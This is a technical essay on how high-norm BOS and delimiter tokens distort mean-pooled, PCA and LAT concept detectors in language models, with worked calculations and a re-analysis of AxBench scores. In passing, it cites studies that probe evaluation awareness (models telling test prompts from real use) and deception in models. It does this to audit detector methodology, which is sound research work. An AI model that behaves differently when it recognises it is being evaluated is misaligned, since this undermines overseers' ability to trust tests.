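In models where some delimiters are high-norm tokens, each one adds its own term to the mean. If their states point the same way as s, these terms add up. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found this alignment in language models that transcribe speech. From layer 2 onwards, the states of sink tokens in the middle of the sequence pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's state, while those of ordinary tokens were close to orthogonal to them. The fixed proportions between massive activations in LLaMA2-7B suggest that the states of high-norm tokens also align in text models.

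With k high-norm delimiters, each of norm D, the component along s becomes roughly (S + kD)/n. In LLaMA2-7B, k is at most 1, S is about 3,040 and D is about 930. For a 100-token text, the pooled component is 30.4 without a full stop or newline and 39.7 with a full stop, about the same as for a 77-token text without one. So a one-line question ending in a question mark and a one-line statement ending in a full stop, each 100 tokens long, would differ by about 9 units because of their punctuation.

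Where many delimiters have high norms, k tends to grow with n, and kD/n no longer shrinks in longer texts. The term then depends on how densely the text uses delimiters, so short sentences or a bulleted list would raise it. In Mixtral-8x7B, most of the high-norm tokens come early in the sequence, so length should still matter.

Text formatting can change a result even when the BOS token is excluded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a project that averaged over prompt tokens, excluding the BOS token and whitespace-only tokens. At one stage, Windows-style line endings that had survived conversion through a spreadsheet format changed how the prompts were tokenized, and this alone changed the sign of a headline result. The paper does not attribute the change to high-norm tokens, and different line endings also alter the other token states, so the cause is unclear.

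### What published studies have measured

A search found no published study that runs the same mean-pooled detector with and without the first token and compares the effect of length. Several studies measure how well length or format alone performs, and a few of these use mean pooling.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the derivation's setting in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from real use, and scored each prompt by its mean dot product with that direction over all tokens. They do not mention excluding the BOS token in their method section. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.816, while prompt length alone reached 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598, so ranking by length falls far short of explaining the result. Fitting the direction on the answer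 tokens of contrasting pairs, such as the same question answered "(A)" in one and "(B)" in the other, also limits the problem. The first token therefore contributes nothing to w, although it can still add w·s/n to each prompt's score.

Length can be a much stronger cue in one dataset than in another. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799 in the refusal data of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, against 0.595 in its data on evaluation awareness. That project excludes the BOS token from its means, so any effect of length on its detectors must come through the other tokens.

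Mean pooling does not always produce a strong length effect. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared a fixed image with texts of different lengths in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space. Length explained less than 1% of the variation in similarity with mean pooling, compared with 21% with CLIP's usual method, which takes the vector at the end of the text. The paper attributes this to CLIP's vectors sharing less of a common direction than those of other models. This agrees with the derivation, in which length is detectable only because s points in a fixed direction along which ordinary tokens have very small components.

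A doubled BOS token should make the length term about twice as large, since the pool then contains 2s. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this error in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. With the duplicate, a detector had an AUROC of 0.534, which is indistinguishable from chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the selected layer. The paper does not interpret the corrected AUROC because it lacks a baseline for this model, so it is unclear how the tokenization error affected the detector.

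Some researchers already exclude the first token as a precaution. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) pools only over content tokens, leaving out BOS and padding, and describes BOS as an attention sink with outlier activations. Such exclusions are sensible, but a paper that reports only the masked result doesn't show how large the effect would have been without the mask.

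### A classifier that sees only length

The simplest control is a classifier whose only input is the number of tokens, n. If the classifier is flexible enough, its AUROC is an upper bound on the AUROC that the first-token effect alone could produce, because s/n contains no information beyond n. Ranking texts by length is not always flexible enough. When one class contains both the shortest and the longest texts, ranking gives an AUROC near 0.5, but a classifier that can assign both extremes to the same class can do well. In models with high-norm delimiters, the classifier should also receive the number of full stops and newlines.

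Text length is also a strong baseline outside the study of internal states. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics of response length often match or beat more elaborate detectors of false statements. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counting hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" identified wrong answers to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.807 for one model. Regressing out output length lowered the AUROC to 0.474.

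A detector does not necessarily use length just because length alone predicts the label well. Angry complaints may be longer than polite ones, in which case a good anger detector would also correlate with length. Finding out whether the detector adds anything beyond length requires test data in which length does not predict the label.

### Length-matched texts

If each positive text has a negative partner with exactly the same number of tokens, the first token adds the same amount to both scores, and the term in s drops out of DiffMean as well. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) uses such pairs to test methods for predicting how many separate propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone has a rank correlation of 0.810 with the right answer. On the equal-length pairs, an established rule-based measure scored 0.416, below the chance level of 0.5, while detectors trained on sentence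 vectors kept part of their signal.

Exact pairs are hard to collect, so some researchers match length distributions instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) began with benchmark questions with a median length of 248 characters and user prompts with a median of 113. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of user prompts from each range, which gave 1,076 texts per class. For a mean-pooled detector, matching token counts would be better than matching character counts, because n is the number of tokens.

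Even with matched lengths, Devbunova's detector responded to prompt format. When she rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, it classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The detector reads the last token, so the first token's share of a mean did not cause this error. In a mean-pooled detector, a multiple-choice layout would also add newlines, which would be high-norm tokens in some models, and matching total length would not remove their contribution.

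Padding the shorter texts is a riskier way to match lengths. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of honest prompts until they were as long as the deceptive ones, and the separation remained perfect on 20 facts. However, it measured the rank of the matrix of states, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. If the states are averaged instead, repeated filler could make the length confound worse. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated tokens can attract as much attention as the first token, and links this to high norms. If 20 filler tokens in a text of 100 all had the first token's coordinate of 3,000 from the invented example, the text's mean for that coordinate would be at least 600 instead of 30.

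### The same detector with and without the first token

The only direct test of the first token's effect is to drop it from the pool, recompute w, rescore the texts and compare the two AUROCs on data where length is uninformative. Dropping the token only when scoring is not enough. In the invented test set, the old w still has a component of −5 along s, where the ordinary tokens contribute only noise, so the AUROC rises from about 0.6 to about 0.87, compared with 0.99 when w is also recomputed.

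The BOS token should stay in the model's input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that all the Gemma models it tested predict text worse without it. Removing the token from the input therefore also changes the other tokens' states, and any of those changes could cause a difference in AUROC.

A detector may still respond to length after the first token is excluded. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that models encode in their states how many tokens of their answer remain. Adding a direction for this count to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. If a score still follows length, ordinary tokens may carry the length information, or the concept may actually be more common in longer texts.

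When all texts share a BOS token, one can estimate its influence before running any of these controls. The dot product w·s is the same for every text, and the first token contributes exactly w·s/n to the mean score of a text of n tokens. In the invented example, w·s is −15,000, so the first token contributes −150 to a text of 100 tokens and −125 to one of 120. This 25-point difference is far larger than the 9 points that come from the concept.

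## PCA and LAT directions fitted on every token

Principal component analysis (PCA) can by itself return a concept direction parallel to s, the state of the first token. PCA subtracts the mean from a set of vectors, then finds the unit vector whose squared dot products with the centred vectors have the largest sum. This unit vector is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is that sum divided by the sum of the centred vectors' squared norms.

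PCA squares lengths when it computes variance, so a vector 30 times as long as the others counts as much as 900 of them. PCA also ignores labels, so the first component is a concept direction only if the concept is the largest source of variation.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues apply PCA to the token states of the positive training texts and use the first component as w. Subtracting the mean removes anything the concept adds equally to every token of these texts, so the only part of the concept's contribution left is the difference in how strongly the tokens express it. They found no significant difference when they fitted PCA on positive and negative texts together. Their definition covers every token, and the calculations below assume that this includes the first token.

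### How first tokens capture the first component

Suppose every text in the earlier invented example has 120 tokens. The ordinary tokens' standard deviation of 10 now applies along each of 100 perpendicular directions, so their states have a norm of about 100, against 3,000 for the first token. If a fraction p of all tokens are first tokens, the gap between them and the rest adds a variance along s of

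p(1 − p) × 3,000²

With p = 1/120, this variance is about 74,400. The ordinary tokens have a total variance of about 9,900, or 99 along each direction. First tokens make up 0.8% of the data but account for about 88% of the variance, so the first component points almost exactly along s. Even if all the ordinary variance lay along a single direction, that direction would become the first component only in texts of more than 900 tokens.

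With this w, mean-pooled scores rank texts by length. Excluding the first token from scoring but not from fitting doesn't help, because ordinary tokens in the example contain no information about the concept along s, so the AUROC is 0.5. Matching text lengths removes the first token's term from DiffMean but doesn't fix the PCA fit, because each text still contains one first token and many ordinary ones, and PCA still picks up the difference between them.

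If each text is averaged before fitting, the effect of s depends on how much text lengths vary. If all texts have the same length, every average contains the same s/n, and subtracting the mean removes it. If lengths have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, the averages have a variance of about 17 along s and about 0.8 along each other direction, so the first component measures text length.

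### A token of dominant norm forces a dominant singular value

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for a matrix X whose rows are the states of a single text. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest length that Xv can have when v has length 1. The squared singular values sum to the total squared norm of the rows, so σ₁² divided by that total is the fraction of the squared norm that lies along one direction.

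Let M be the squared norm of the first token's state s, and R the sum of the squared norms of the other states. Let α be the average squared cosine between s and the other states, weighted by their squared norms. The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

To prove it, take v to be the vector of length 1 that points along s. The first row then contributes M to the squared length of Xv, and each other row contributes its squared norm times the squared cosine of its angle with s. These contributions add up to M + αR, and the best v must do at least as well. With c = M/R, the share of the total along the top direction is at least

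(c + α)/(c + 1)

For one text in the invented example, M is 9,000,000, R is 1,190,000 and α is 0.01. This gives c ≈ 7.6 and a share of at least 88%.

The inequality holds for any non-zero row of any matrix, but it is informative only when c is large or α is close to 1. Unlike a PCA fit, it covers one text and subtracts no mean. Stacking many texts with the same first state multiplies M and R by the same factor, so the bound doesn't change. For centred data, the calculation with p(1 − p) replaces the inequality and gives nearly the same share.

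The analysis also considers only one massive row. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that several massive rows would push the states towards a subspace with a few dimensions, not necessarily a single direction. If the high-norm tokens are nearly parallel, they still reinforce a single direction. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes this happening in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where some tokens become sinks only midway through the layers. At layer 22, the feed-forward block amplifies the part of their states that lines up with the BOS token's state and suppresses the rest.

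Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the theorem to explain compression valleys. Earlier work had found that the states of a text occupy fewer effective directions in the middle layers than before or after. The usual measure is an entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the total that belongs to the j-th singular value. H is high when the shares are equal and zero when one direction holds everything.

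The experiment used about 7,500 school mathematics problems and six models: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. The entropy fell at the layers where the BOS token's norm jumped, and the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and norm had an average correlation of −0.9. The bounds, averaged over 100 texts, were almost exact in the middle layers of Pythia-410M.

They also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the entropy measure stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the norm grows in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when they blocked every stage. These results are good evidence that one token produces most of the measured compression, but they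 don't show that the states of ordinary tokens are compressed.

### Refitting PCA without the high-norm tokens

Refitting PCA after removing the suspect tokens shows how much of the first component they were responsible for. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report this check for the middle layers of several models. Their subject is sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a state from a few learned directions, but the check applies to any PCA fit. The table gives the first component's share of the variance in Wikipedia text cut to at most 128 tokens:

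| Model and tokenizer setting | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

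In GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token, one token per text accounts for nearly all of the dominance. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the share is still 91.3% after dropping the first position, so other tokens probably have high norms too. Published tests of the similar Llama-3-8B on a short text found massive activations only at the first token.

The Gemma-2-2B result looks like it comes from the left-padding mistake, because dropping the BOS token by identity helps much more than dropping the first column of the batch. With texts of up to 512 tokens, dropping the first column left the share at exactly 70.79%, as it would if that column held only padding. Delisle and Tan don't discuss the cause, so the padding explanation is an inference.

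A norm threshold works for Qwen models, where the positional mask fails. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each removed the same 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token text, and the first component's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The choice of cut-off mattered at layer 30, where 20 times the median removed no tokens, while 5 and 10 times the median cut the share from 75% to about 8%.

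The amount of correction needed also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the first principal component accounts for 5% of the variance in the vectors entering the first layer, more than 90% from the fourth layer to the eighth, and 45% in the eleventh. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounts for more than about 5%, so training causes the component's dominance.

Delisle and Tan also measured how much a classifier can learn from this component. They averaged the states of up to 64 tokens per text and trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on four datasets. Across eight models, average accuracy was 79% to 86% with the full state and 38% to 40% with the first component alone. Guessing would give about 35% if the classes were equally common. The small excess over guessing could reflect text length, since the states were averaged over each text's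 tokens. Removing the first component from the full state changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

This is the closest published measurement to a captured PCA detector, although Delisle and Tan fitted the component on general text instead of a concept's positive examples. A classifier that performs equally well without the dominant direction can't be relying on it, which casts doubt on the suggestion by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that compression itself makes classification easier in the middle layers.

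Removing the high-norm tokens does not ensure that PCA finds the concept. PCA selects the direction of greatest variance, and topic, sentence position or writing style could each vary more among the positive texts than the concept does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component after removal explains only 2.9% of the variance.

### What LAT's scaling changes

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between states. Wu and colleagues pair the token states of the training texts at random and compute, for each pair,

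δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The direction w is the first principal component of these differences. Dividing each difference by its norm gives it a length of 1, which removes most of the first tokens' influence.

In the invented example, a random pair contains exactly one first token with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 1.7%. Without the division, such a pair has a squared difference of about 9,010,000, compared with 20,000 for a pair of ordinary tokens. These mixed pairs would supply about 88% of the total squared difference, as in plain PCA. With the division, all pairs count equally, and the mixed pairs' share falls to 1.7%.

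The mixed pairs can determine the first component even though they contribute only 1.7% of the variance, because nearly all of that variance lies along the direction of s. The ordinary pairs contribute the other 98.3%, but in the example it is spread evenly over 100 directions, so each has just under 1%. The direction of s has this share plus nearly all of the 1.7%, which makes it the first component.

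Real states vary more along some directions than others, which makes it harder for first tokens to capture the LAT direction. Without high-norm tokens, one direction accounts for 2.9% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's states. If it has the same share of the scaled differences between ordinary tokens, LAT would return it in texts of 120 tokens, but would return the first-token direction in texts shorter than about 70. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding share is 14.9%, so first tokens would capture the LAT direction only in texts shorter than about 15 tokens. AxBench uses instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models and texts that contain both an instruction and a response, so first tokens probably did not capture its LAT directions. This estimate is rough because it applies shares measured on unscaled states from Wikipedia text and assumes one high-norm token per text. If a text had several high-norm tokens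 pointing the same way, the share of pairs that mix a high-norm token with an ordinary one would be several times higher.

Two BOS tokens can also end up in the same pair. AxBench has 144 training texts per concept, so with 120 tokens each, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.6 out of 8,640. If the two states are identical, the formula divides zero by zero, and the code has to skip the pair. If they differ only by rounding, the division scales the rounding error up to length 1, but one pair has almost no effect on the fit.

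Forming the pairs differently can avoid this problem. If each token is paired with the token at the same position in another text, BOS tokens are paired only with other BOS tokens, and their differences contain no s. Taking one late token from each text also excludes first tokens. With either method, the first component may still not be the concept. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), PCA on differences between pairs of words in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b mainly recovered the difference in length between the words' last tokens.

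### The cosine with the first token's state

Computing the cosine between w and s (w·s divided by the product of their norms) is a quicker check than refitting. A value near −1 is as suspicious as one near 1, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

A search found no paper that reports this cosine for a PCA or LAT concept direction, but Delisle and Tan report a closely related measurement in Pythia-1.4B. At layer 12, the first principal component has an absolute cosine of 0.949 with the mean of the training states, and a token's coordinate along it has an absolute correlation above 0.999 with the token's norm. A detector using this direction would in effect measure norms.

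The cosine should also be computed for tokens elsewhere in the text whose norms exceed a threshold, since their states may not all be parallel to s. If any of these cosines is large, refitting without the tokens shows whether the fitted direction changes.

A small cosine means that the first token did not determine the fitted direction, but the token can still dominate the scores. A cosine of 1/64 is typical for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. In the invented example, with a w of length 1, that cosine gives the first token a score of about 47, while the scores of ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 10. The token therefore has to be left out of both fitting and scoring.

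## AxBench: taking the highest token score in a text

AxBench tests DiffMean, PCA and LAT directions on the same detection task, and defines a text's score as the highest score of any of its tokens. DiffMean was close to perfect, while PCA and LAT did much worse. A gap like that could arise if the BOS token had the highest score in every text, but it could also arise because PCA and LAT choose their directions without labels.

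### How the texts were made

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of the four model-layer pairs, they sampled 500 concepts from public descriptions of what the learned directions in sparse autoencoders respond to. A typical concept is "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts.

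Every text consists of an instruction and a response. For the positive texts, the instructions come from the concept's genre (prose, code or mathematics), and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote responses that incorporate the concept. For the ordinary negatives, which all concepts share, the Gemma model under test responded to instructions from all three genres (70% prose, 15% code and 15% mathematics).

The test set, unlike the training set, also contains hard negatives. To make one, GPT-4o mini finds a word related to the concept that has a second, unrelated meaning, then writes a response that uses the word with that second meaning. For a concept about rivers, the response could be about a bank that lends money.

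In training, the two classes differ in author as well as in concept. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to write plain text without extra formatting, whereas the samples of Gemma's output they print are full of bold headings and bulleted lists. A direction fitted on these texts can capture layout along with the concept. In the test set, GPT-4o mini wrote both the positives and the hard negatives, so authorship doesn't help distinguish them.

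### The scores

The table shows average AUROCs over the 500 concepts in each setting:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE, direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
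| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |

"Probe" is a linear classifier trained on single tokens, each given the label of its text. In "Prompt", a language model rates the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. "SAE" uses a sparse autoencoder direction, and the concept comes from that direction's published description. The difference between DiffMean and the probe is not statistically significant.

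The bag-of-words classifier splits a text at spaces and line breaks, counts the words, and applies a logistic regression trained on the same 144 texts, without using the model's internal states. Its average is only 0.028 below DiffMean's, so word counts are enough to do well on this test. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models. Some of the words it relies on are probably legitimate evidence of the concept, since a text about rental services will tend to contain "rent". Others may be signs of authorship, such as the asterisks in Gemma's lists. The counts also reflect text length if they are not divided by it. The result doesn't show that DiffMean uses the same cues, but it does make an AUROC of 0.94 here weak evidence that a detector uses anything beyond vocabulary.

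Bag of words has no layers, so its range from 0.904 to 0.931 must come from the different concepts and texts in each setting. A difference of two or three hundredths between columns is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better than another. The drop in LAT from 0.809 to 0.572 is far too large to be explained by the change in concepts and texts.

### Maximum or mean?

AxBench is inconsistent about how it combines token scores into a text-level score. It gives the maximum in its formal definition of the detection task, its procedure for choosing SAE directions with labels, and its description of two gradient-based baselines, but the results section gives the mean. The README for Wu and colleagues' code lists the commands for running the test but not the pooling rule. The source files would settle the question, but an attempt to open them failed. The rule is probably the maximum, since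 the formal definition and two other passages agree on it.

Neither the paper's text nor the README states which tokens the detectors skip. Gemma's chat template starts every conversation with the same tokens: the BOS token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "user" and a newline. If the code skips these tokens, the failures described next did not occur in AxBench's scores, but they would affect anyone who repeated the test without skipping them.

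### How a BOS token wins every maximum

In the earlier invented example, the first token has a norm of 3,000 and the others have norms of 100. If the concept direction w has length 1, a token's score is its norm times the cosine between its state and w, so no ordinary token can score above 100. The first token scores 3,000 times its cosine with w. If that cosine exceeds 1/30, the first token has the highest score in every text, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

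A ratio of 30 is plausible for Gemma. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component explained 76.5% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B when they included the BOS token, in texts of up to 128 tokens. If one BOS token in every 128 tokens accounted for all of that variance, its state would be about 20 times as far from the average ordinary state as ordinary states typically are.

A cosine much smaller than 1/30 is usually enough to give the first token the highest score, because ordinary tokens rarely point straight along w. In the invented example, ordinary tokens' scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the highest of 119 is typically about 26. A first token with a cosine of 0.01 scores 30, which is the highest score in about 85% of texts that don't express the concept. With the earlier cosine of 1/64, it scores 47, and an ordinary token scores higher in only about one such text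 in 6,000.

Some positive texts may still escape if they contain a token that expresses the concept very strongly. The first token then acts as a floor: any text whose own maximum is lower gets the floor's score instead. Suppose a fraction t of the positive texts rises above the floor and no negative text does. Those positives outrank every negative, and all the other pairs are ties, which count as half. This gives

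AUROC = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

If 60% of the positives score above the floor, the AUROC is 0.8. A researcher would probably conclude that the concept direction is mediocre, although it might separate the texts perfectly if the first token were excluded.

If the first token has a negative cosine with a direction, it never has the highest score in the text, so max pooling is safer than mean pooling for half of all possible directions.

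For DiffMean, the sign of the cosine can depend on text length. As shown earlier, fitting on all tokens adds the term s(1/L⁺ − 1/L⁻) to w, where L⁺ and L⁻ are the average lengths of the positive and negative texts. Suppose the concept contributes 3 units to w along an axis perpendicular to s, and the negatives average 120 tokens:

| Average length of positive texts | Component of w along s | Score of the first token | Effect on the maximum |
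|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 0.42 | about 1,270 | First token wins in every text |
| 122 | −0.41 | about −1,230 | None |

No ordinary token can score above about 303 with either direction, because w has a norm of about 3.03. Both directions point almost exactly along the concept axis and would detect the concept equally well if the first token were excluded. When it is included, a difference of four tokens in average text length determines whether the detector works or has an AUROC of 0.5.

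AxBench's results limit how many concepts can have had a constant maximum, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a fraction q of concepts had that AUROC and the rest had a perfect 1, the average would be 1 − q/2. DiffMean's average of 0.942 therefore means that at most 12% of concepts had a constant maximum. This doesn't prove that a mask removed the BOS token. All concepts share the same negatives, so if those texts are shorter than most positives, w·s would be negative for most concepts and the BOS token would do no harm even without a mask.

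### Why a constant maximum can go unnoticed

Wu and colleagues rescale each concept's pooled scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This has no effect on AUROC when the scores vary. When every text has the same maximum, the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, rounding can make the same BOS state differ slightly between batches, and the rescaling then stretches these differences over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the output looks like an ordinary spread of scores.

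F1, which AxBench also reports, can make the failure look mild. It combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged, and AxBench chooses the threshold that makes it highest. For a constant score, the best choice is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are positive but only 0.02 when 1% are. Wu and colleagues tested both proportions, adding 3,600 negatives for the second, and report that LAT and PCA degraded substantially. A constant maximum would have this effect, but so would any weak detector, because false alarms increase relative to correct detections when positives are rare.

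Recording which token scored highest in each text is a more direct check. It takes almost no extra computation, because the software has to find that token anyway. If the token is at position 1 in nearly every text, the detector has failed, and no statistics on the scores are needed to show this. If the highest-scoring tokens are mostly full stops or line breaks, the concept direction should be examined more closely.

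### When a delimiter wins

In models where delimiters have high norms, masking the BOS token can leave a delimiter with the highest score. The score then depends on which delimiters a text contains, so the detector measures layout. The following argument about AxBench is an inference from how its data were built. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect, and Oh and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma-2 models have massive activations only at the BOS token. The effect matters more for anyone who runs the same texts through a model such as LLaMA2-70B.

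Between 21% and 28% of the concepts in each setting belong to the code genre. Their positive texts are responses to programming tasks, while 85% of the ordinary negatives are prose or mathematics. Suppose the highest-scoring token in every code text occurs only in code, such as a line break followed by an indent, and always gets the same score. Every positive text then outranks 85% of the negatives and ties with the remaining 15%, so the AUROC is 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. A detector that only distinguishes code from other text would do about as well as bag of words.

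Hard negatives should lower this figure if they are also code, but code concepts may have few of them. Under the prompt for related words, GPT-4o mini is supposed to return none if the concept refers to a specific technical term or a computer program. Without related words, there is no second meaning to build a hard negative from.

The number of training texts leaves some doubt about whether the shortcut exists in training. Each setting has 36,216 texts, which equals 72 positives for each of the 500 concepts plus 216 shared negatives. Since 216 is three times 72, there may be a separate set of 72 negatives for each genre. If code concepts were trained against only code negatives, layout would be a much weaker cue in training. However, the paper describes using instructions from all genres in fixed proportions, which suggests that the negatives were not separated by genre.

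### Comparing methods that mask different tokens

A benchmark can rank two otherwise identical detectors differently if only one of them skips the BOS token. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.94 when they skip it, but for half of the concepts, including it gives it the highest score in every text. Because the BOS token's score is the same in every text, the AUROC for those concepts falls to 0.5, and the detector that includes the token averages (0.94 + 0.5)/2 = 0.72. If that detector is the baseline and the other is a new method, the paper will report an improvement of 0.22 that comes entirely from skipping the BOS token.

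A mask can also inflate a score by leaving in tokens that reveal the class. In AxBench, the instruction comes from a fixed pool, and GPT-4o mini works the concept into the response. Under causal attention, the states of the instruction's tokens can't reflect the response that follows, but they can still reveal the genre. For example, a request for a Python program identifies the text as code, which by the calculation above can give a score of up to 0.925 for a code concept against ordinary negatives. A detector that pools over the whole conversation can use this cue, while one that pools over the response alone has to detect code, or the concept, in the response itself. A higher score for the first detector would therefore not show that it detects the concept better.

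A fair comparison must give every method the same mask, but leaving all tokens in for every method can still favour those that learn to ignore the BOS token, such as the probe. In the probe's training data, the BOS token has the same state s in every text but is labelled positive in half of the texts and negative in the other half. The loss on these tokens is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.5, which requires w·s = 0. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a direction in which the BOS token scores zero, well below the usual maximum of the other tokens. DiffMean has no such correction, so without a mask the probe could beat it for this reason alone. In AxBench, the probe averages 0.940 and DiffMean 0.942, so there is no sign that the lack of a mask lowered DiffMean's score.

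Several methods in AxBench, including the sparse autoencoders, replace negative token scores with zero, which has a similar effect on means. If the results section is right that the test used means, the BOS token in the earlier DiffMean example would lower the mean score of a 120-token text by 125 points, but it would add nothing in a detector that sets negative scores to zero. The replacement makes no such difference under max pooling.

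Wu and colleagues did test one case of unequal treatment, in the steering half of their benchmark. Steering means adding a concept direction to the model's states to change its output. They scaled the addition in proportion to the direction's highest activation. For most methods they measured this maximum on the detection texts, but for sparse autoencoders they took it from Neuronpedia, the site that publishes the descriptions. When they measured it the same way for all methods, the autoencoders' steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 2, and they report that most of the differences were not significant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's low ranking of sparse autoencoders in steering, but not in detection.

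Token masks would be worth checking in the same way. If a BOS token supplied the highest activation for one method and an ordinary token supplied it for another, the two methods would get very different steering strengths. In the invented example, a first token with a cosine of 0.5 scores 1,500, almost 60 times the typical maximum of 26 among ordinary tokens. The search over steering factors might compensate for part of this difference, but only if its range were wide enough.

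### What low PCA and LAT scores can and cannot prove

PCA and LAT choose their directions without labels, which may explain their low scores. Blaming high-norm tokens would be premature, even though both methods can return a direction parallel to s. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.695, between PCA and LAT. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to choose the best direction from the same autoencoders, the average rose to 0.917. The model's states were the same in both cases, so the autoencoders' low score came mainly from choosing a direction without labels.

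The pattern across layers is inconclusive. PCA and LAT score lowest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, roughly the middle of the model, where a large BOS norm would be expected. But the sparse autoencoders also score lowest there, and their directions were not fitted on AxBench's texts. DiffMean scores highest at the same layer. Including the BOS token in both fitting and scoring could have harmed DiffMean as well, although a negative w·s would have protected it.

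The BOS token cannot have supplied the maximum for every concept under PCA or LAT, because both methods would then have scored exactly 0.5, and their averages were higher in all four settings. By the same bound as before, PCA's average of 0.652 allows a constant maximum for at most 70% of concepts, and LAT's 0.712 for at most 58%. Both limits are high enough that heavy contamination remains possible.

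The averages are also evidence about whether token scores were pooled by maximum or mean. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. Under mean pooling, reversing w reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.2. With random signs, the average over 500 concepts would be close to 0.5. Under max pooling, reversing w selects different tokens. If a few tokens express the concept with very high scores, the maximum picks them out under one sign, giving an AUROC of, say, 0.8. Under the other sign, it comes from the opposite end of the range, and the AUROC may be about 0.5. The average is then 0.65, close to what PCA achieved. This supports the maximum only modestly, because the software's sign convention could also have favoured the concept.

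The two gradient-based baselines, which measure how strongly a classifier's output depends on each token, had average AUROCs of 0.426 and 0.246. A maximum that is the same for every text would give 0.5, so for the second baseline, positive texts must have scored systematically lower than negative ones. Reversing its order would have given 0.754, higher than LAT. A concept direction with the wrong sign can't explain this, because these baselines add up absolute values and have no concept direction. Something other than the amount of the concept separated the classes, and the reported averages don't show what.

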